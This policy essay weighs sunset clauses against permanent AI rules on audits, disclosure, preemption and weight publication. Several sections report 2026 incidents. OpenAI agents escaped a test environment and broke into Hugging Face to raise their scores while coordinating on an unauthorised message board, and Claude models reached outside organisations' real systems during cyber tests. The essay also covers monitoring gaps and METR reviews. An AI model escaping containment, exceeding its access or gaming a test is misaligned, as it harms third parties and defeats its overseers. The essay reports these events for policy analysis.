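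Supporters of a strict precautionary principle would ban frontier AI development, or license it as governments license medicines, until developers can prove that their systems are safe. They want to be able to stop development before it causes a disaster.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reject both approaches. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that its military uses will require some government oversight, and that governments need years to prepare to provide it. They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and spend heavily on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. Given the stakes, they would accept even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money.

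This argument is convincing for spending, because the most a government can lose is what it spends. It is less convincing for legal powers, because a power with a 5 percent chance of helping may also have a 5 percent chance of doing serious damage. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) admits that the plan may look to a libertarian like giving the government a new power and promising that it won't invent reasons to use it.

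### What three quiet years would show

Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent, and that audits halve it if they work and leave it unchanged if they don't. A legislature that starts out 60 percent sure its audits work should be 60.4 percent sure after three years without a catastrophe. To become 90 percent sure from this evidence alone, it would need more than 350 years without one.

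Legislators can learn faster by counting events that are more common than disasters, such as near misses. For example, models might break out of their test environments ten times a year on average if audits are useless and five times a year if they work. A total of 15 escapes over three years would then be about 100 times as likely with working audits as with useless ones.

But somebody has to find the near misses first. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering records to share with METR, the AI evaluation organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million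 records and found nothing else as serious.

An audit law would probably lead to more searches like these, which could make the law look worse than it is. If companies noticed only 10 of 30 escapes before the law and all 15 after it, the official count would rise even though the real number had halved.

Legislators could also ask experts to assess the models directly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"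 and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A legislature that received that review a year before an audit law expired would have little reason to relax, because the models' abilities may not still be limited when the law expires. The review also doesn't help much in deciding whether audits reduce the risk, because that requires a way to measure the risk with and without them.

Setting a warning threshold in advance doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research.

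A three-year trial is better at exposing useless audits than at proving that audits prevent disasters. If auditors find no safety failures at any company, or developers ignore the auditors' findings, legislators have good reason to change the law. If auditors find serious failures and developers fix them, the audits are useful, though nobody will know whether any of those failures would have led to a catastrophe.

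### What the Hugging Face break-in taught

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provided evidence about frontier AI risks that three years without such an incident could not have. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the agents found an unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face for information that helped them score higher on the test.

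OpenAI let outside researchers investigate on site for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They were two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

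These findings can help legislators decide what a rule should cover. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitored agents on its internal coding platform but did not, by default, monitor models under evaluation. An audit that compared the company's conduct only with its published safety plan could have missed this gap if the plan didn't mention it. By November, OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

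OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic also changed its account of its own incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint that the company told Congress to see them as the result of a "misconfiguration", a position it later retreated from. A legislature that votes on renewal just after an incident may therefore be relying on the developer's first explanation, which could be wrong.

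One incident doesn't show whether a rule works, and waiting for incidents is a dangerous way to learn. Booth notes that the consequences could have been much worse if the agents had got into a hospital or a power grid.

### The formula and a rare catastrophe

In the earlier calculation, good audits were worth $10 million a year more than they cost, and a sunset was better than a permanent law only if the chance of an accidental lapse was below 16 percent. Suppose now that a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and that good audits reduce its yearly chance by one in a thousand. On average they prevent $100 million of damage a year. If *B* rises from 10 to 100, ignoring the small cost of the audits, and the other numbers stay the same, the condition becomes

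0.6 × 100 × *l* < 0.96

The sunset is now better than a permanent law only if the chance of an accidental lapse is below 1.6 percent. A federal drafter can't count on that, because Congress let the cybersecurity information-sharing law lapse twice within about four months. With a 10 percent chance of accidental lapse, the sunset would lose about $35 million over ten years compared with a permanent law, whereas it gained $2.5 million in the original example.

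This argument for permanence depends on a number nobody can measure. If good audits reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, *B* would be back at 10, and no three-year trial could distinguish the two reductions. Anyone can use the formula to justify a permanent rule by assuming a large enough disaster. Winter and Bullock discuss the extreme version, in which human extinction counts as an infinite loss that outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the benefits could be just as large as the risks.

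In the opposite case, the rule itself does the great damage. A law that lets only three licensed companies train frontier models might prevent a disaster, or it might give those companies enormous power and delay useful medicines for years. Suppose *C*, the yearly cost of a bad rule, is $120 million instead of $12 million, and *B* is again $10 million. A legislature that was 60 percent sure of the law should reject it even with an end date, because it could expect to lose $126 million in the first three years alone. The table therefore also shows the results for a legislature that is 95 percent sure.

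| Case | Chance the rule is good | *B* | *C* | Bad rules renewed | The sunset wins only if accidental lapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit law | 60% | 10 | 12 | 70% | 16% |
| Audits against a rare catastrophe | 60% | 100 | 12 | 70% | 1.6% |
| Licensing law, cheap mistake | 95% | 10 | 12 | 70% | 1.3% |
| Licensing law, costly mistake | 95% | 10 | 120 | 70% | 13% |
| Costly mistake, powerful licence holders | 95% | 10 | 120 | 90% | It never wins |

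An end date is much more valuable when a mistake would do serious harm, even if legislators are almost sure the rule is right. But the three companies in the last row would fight hard to keep the law that gave them their position. If they could get a bad law renewed 90 percent of the time, an end date would remove it no more often than ordinary repeal. A legislature that expects this should not grant the privilege, because it can't rely on the end date to take it back.

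### Harm that nobody can undo

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. If a regulator lets a developer publish a frontier model's weights for two years, the developer has to take the files off its website when the permission ends, but people all over the world keep their copies. A two-year ban on publishing leaves both options open, because the developer can still publish the weights or keep them private when the ban ends.

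Delay can also do irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock cite the argument that excessive regulation made nuclear power too expensive, and that the air pollution nuclear plants could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. A ban also preserves less if a developer in another country publishes a similar model. But the harm from delay usually builds up over time, so ending a bad ban early avoids much of it, whereas withdrawing permission early doesn't remove copies of a model that have already been made.

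The timing of a safeguard matters more when the harm is irreversible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, though it describes Anthropic's defences as likely to work against both. If a model quietly inserts errors into a company's code, monitoring can find them later and engineers can repair them, but if it helps someone release a virus, a report the next day is too late. A yearly audit can also come too late, because a developer could pass in January, release a dangerous model in February and face no further audit until the following year. For irreversible harms, a temporary audit law should require a check before each release.

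### Rules that change as fast as the models

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that as technology changes, a fixed rule can become irrelevant because developers find ways around it, or harmful because it locks in outdated assumptions. In it, Thibault Schrepel concludes that "specific rules must die for regulatory systems to live", much as a body replaces its cells.

A sunset clause removes an old rule but does not replace it. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. A five-year limit would have ended that law, but Congress would still have had to write any new rules for copying music on computers. If a dangerous model appears that an old threshold doesn't cover, setting a new threshold matters more to the public than letting the old one expire.

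Developers can revise their own safety policies much faster than Congress can pass a law. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons that had changed since its previous report. Such revisions can also weaken a policy. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, criticised Anthropic for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

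A commitment written for earlier models can become unworkable, but a company under commercial pressure has a reason to reach that conclusion too early. A regulator is slower to revise a rule but has less to gain from loosening it. An end date can be a backstop in case the regulator stops revising the rule.

### Who would want a rule to lapse

Companies can weaken a rule before it takes effect. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier developers, wrote in a post quoted in Booth's article that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz for the weaker version that the governor signed. This is the sponsor's account, but it suggests that some of the same companies would lobby again when such a law came up for renewal.

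An AI developer can support one safety law and try to block others. Amodei says that Anthropic supported California's SB 53 when this was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But a draft federal bill that leaked from the company in 2026 would have preempted a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Legislators should therefore ask who would gain if each duty or exemption lapsed.

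Public opinion could also change the balance. Bullock suggests that if a surge of public concern made regulation unavoidable, companies might prefer a government that could regulate competently. An incident shortly before an expiry date could make it hard for any company to oppose renewal. But lawmakers can't predict incidents when they set the date, and if several years pass without one, companies may be the only ones still paying attention.

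### Staff and access

Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, according to Bullock. In one test, it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, but no longer does so by default. A capable government tester can find things that a company might miss, but it can also cause an incident.

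Even good staff learn little without access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report for their October review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Examples that appeared in the internal report but not the public one led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers can't see most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, especially if faster progress is itself a risk. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a legislator voting on renewal would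 have to take METR's judgement on trust. A law can reduce this problem by giving a public body, such as the Government Accountability Office, the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality.

A government may struggle to hire experts before it passes any rules, because experts need a reason to join and something to examine. Bullock would create a legal framework even under a Commerce Secretary who doubts the risks, because later officials could use it.

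A legislature that fears both an unprepared government and an overeager one could give an agency permanent funding and a permanent right to information, but put an end date on its power to impose restrictions. If that power lapsed by accident, the agency could still warn Congress about a dangerous model. But it would have lost the power most likely to prevent a catastrophe, so this arrangement suits powers whose mistaken use would do more harm than a lapse.

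### Applying the questions to five measures

| Measure | Will a trial show whether it works? | Can anyone undo the harm from a mistake? | Can it keep up? | Who gains if it lapses? | Can the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Partly, within a few years | Mostly | Yes, if the regulator can redefine an incident | Developers with something to hide | Yes, with a modest staff |
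| Independent audits | It can expose useless audits | Not if a missed audit leads to catastrophe | Yes, if the regulator can change the tests | Developers that dislike the cost | Only with full access |
| Preemption of state law | It hides what states would have done | Partly | Usually only Congress can change it | States that want stronger rules | Less, because fewer states try anything |
| Waiver for a medical product | Yes, often within months | Not for patients already hurt | Yes, if checks restart when the model changes | The firm's competitors | Yes, with medical experts |
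| Permission to publish weights | Probably too late | No | No | Hardly anyone | Little, once copies spread |

**Disclosure duties** suit a permanent law with a mandatory review. Their value comes from comparing reports over many years, and a lapse would interrupt the record just when a new model made it useful. The best argument for an end date is that the reports may contain little useful information. Bullock complains that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, meets the requirements of California's law with only a cursory account of its safety practices. A regulator can fix that by setting a minimum standard, whereas letting the duty expire would end the requirement to publish anything.

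The review should also look at which incidents companies have to report. According to Booth, the California and New York laws cover an incident only if it risks harm on the scale of the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. A lower threshold would bring in more near misses and more false alarms. Employees can also provide information, but Bullock notes that the draft Great American AI Act would protect whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law. An engineer who warned officials about a dangerous but legal training run would not be protected.

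The choice is less clear for **independent audits**. A legislature that values them mainly for finding everyday security faults can reasonably choose a sunset, if it rarely lets laws lapse by accident. If it wants them to prevent a rare catastrophe, it should make the duty permanent, require a review, and let the regulator revise the list of tests. Either way, failing an audit needs to have consequences. Bullock points out that the June draft doesn't make clear what happens when an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate. If developers could ignore the findings, a trial would show only that audits without enforcement don't change much.

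**Preemption of state law** is the best candidate for a sunset clause. A permanent ban on state AI laws can stop fifty legislatures from responding to a risk that nobody foresaw in 2026, and the companies it protects have the money to defend it. Temporary preemption still gives developers a single set of rules while it lasts, and Congress can renew it if the federal rules work. As in the clause for the Frontier Audit Act, preemption should end early if the federal duties never begin.

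A waiver for a medical product fits a regulatory sandbox because the outcomes are frequent and doctors know how to judge them. Suppose doctors make a mistake in 2 percent of prescription renewals, and a firm says its software makes half as many. A trial with about 2,300 renewals in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A service that handled 100 renewals a day could complete its 2,300 in under a month. Very rare harms would take longer to find. The waiver should end with the trial unless the results justify changing the rule.

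Temporary tools don't suit permission to publish a frontier model's weights, because ending the permission wouldn't retrieve the copies. An emergency order could stop a developer before publication but would be nearly useless afterwards. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, recommended against restricting the publication of weights at that stage, and advised the government to gather evidence and prepare to act. Under that approach, the government could still restrict future models, but not those whose weights had already been published.

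If legislators want a temporary rule, they should put the time limit on the restriction rather than on the permission to publish. For example, a law could delay publication of a model's weights for 90 days while government testers and outside researchers examined the model under controlled access. The developer could then publish unless the regulator specifically found a catastrophic risk, and a court could review that finding. Testers might still miss a danger that appears only after someone modifies the weights. But an indefinite ban would leave a few companies in control of the most capable models, and those companies would have good reason to support its renewal.
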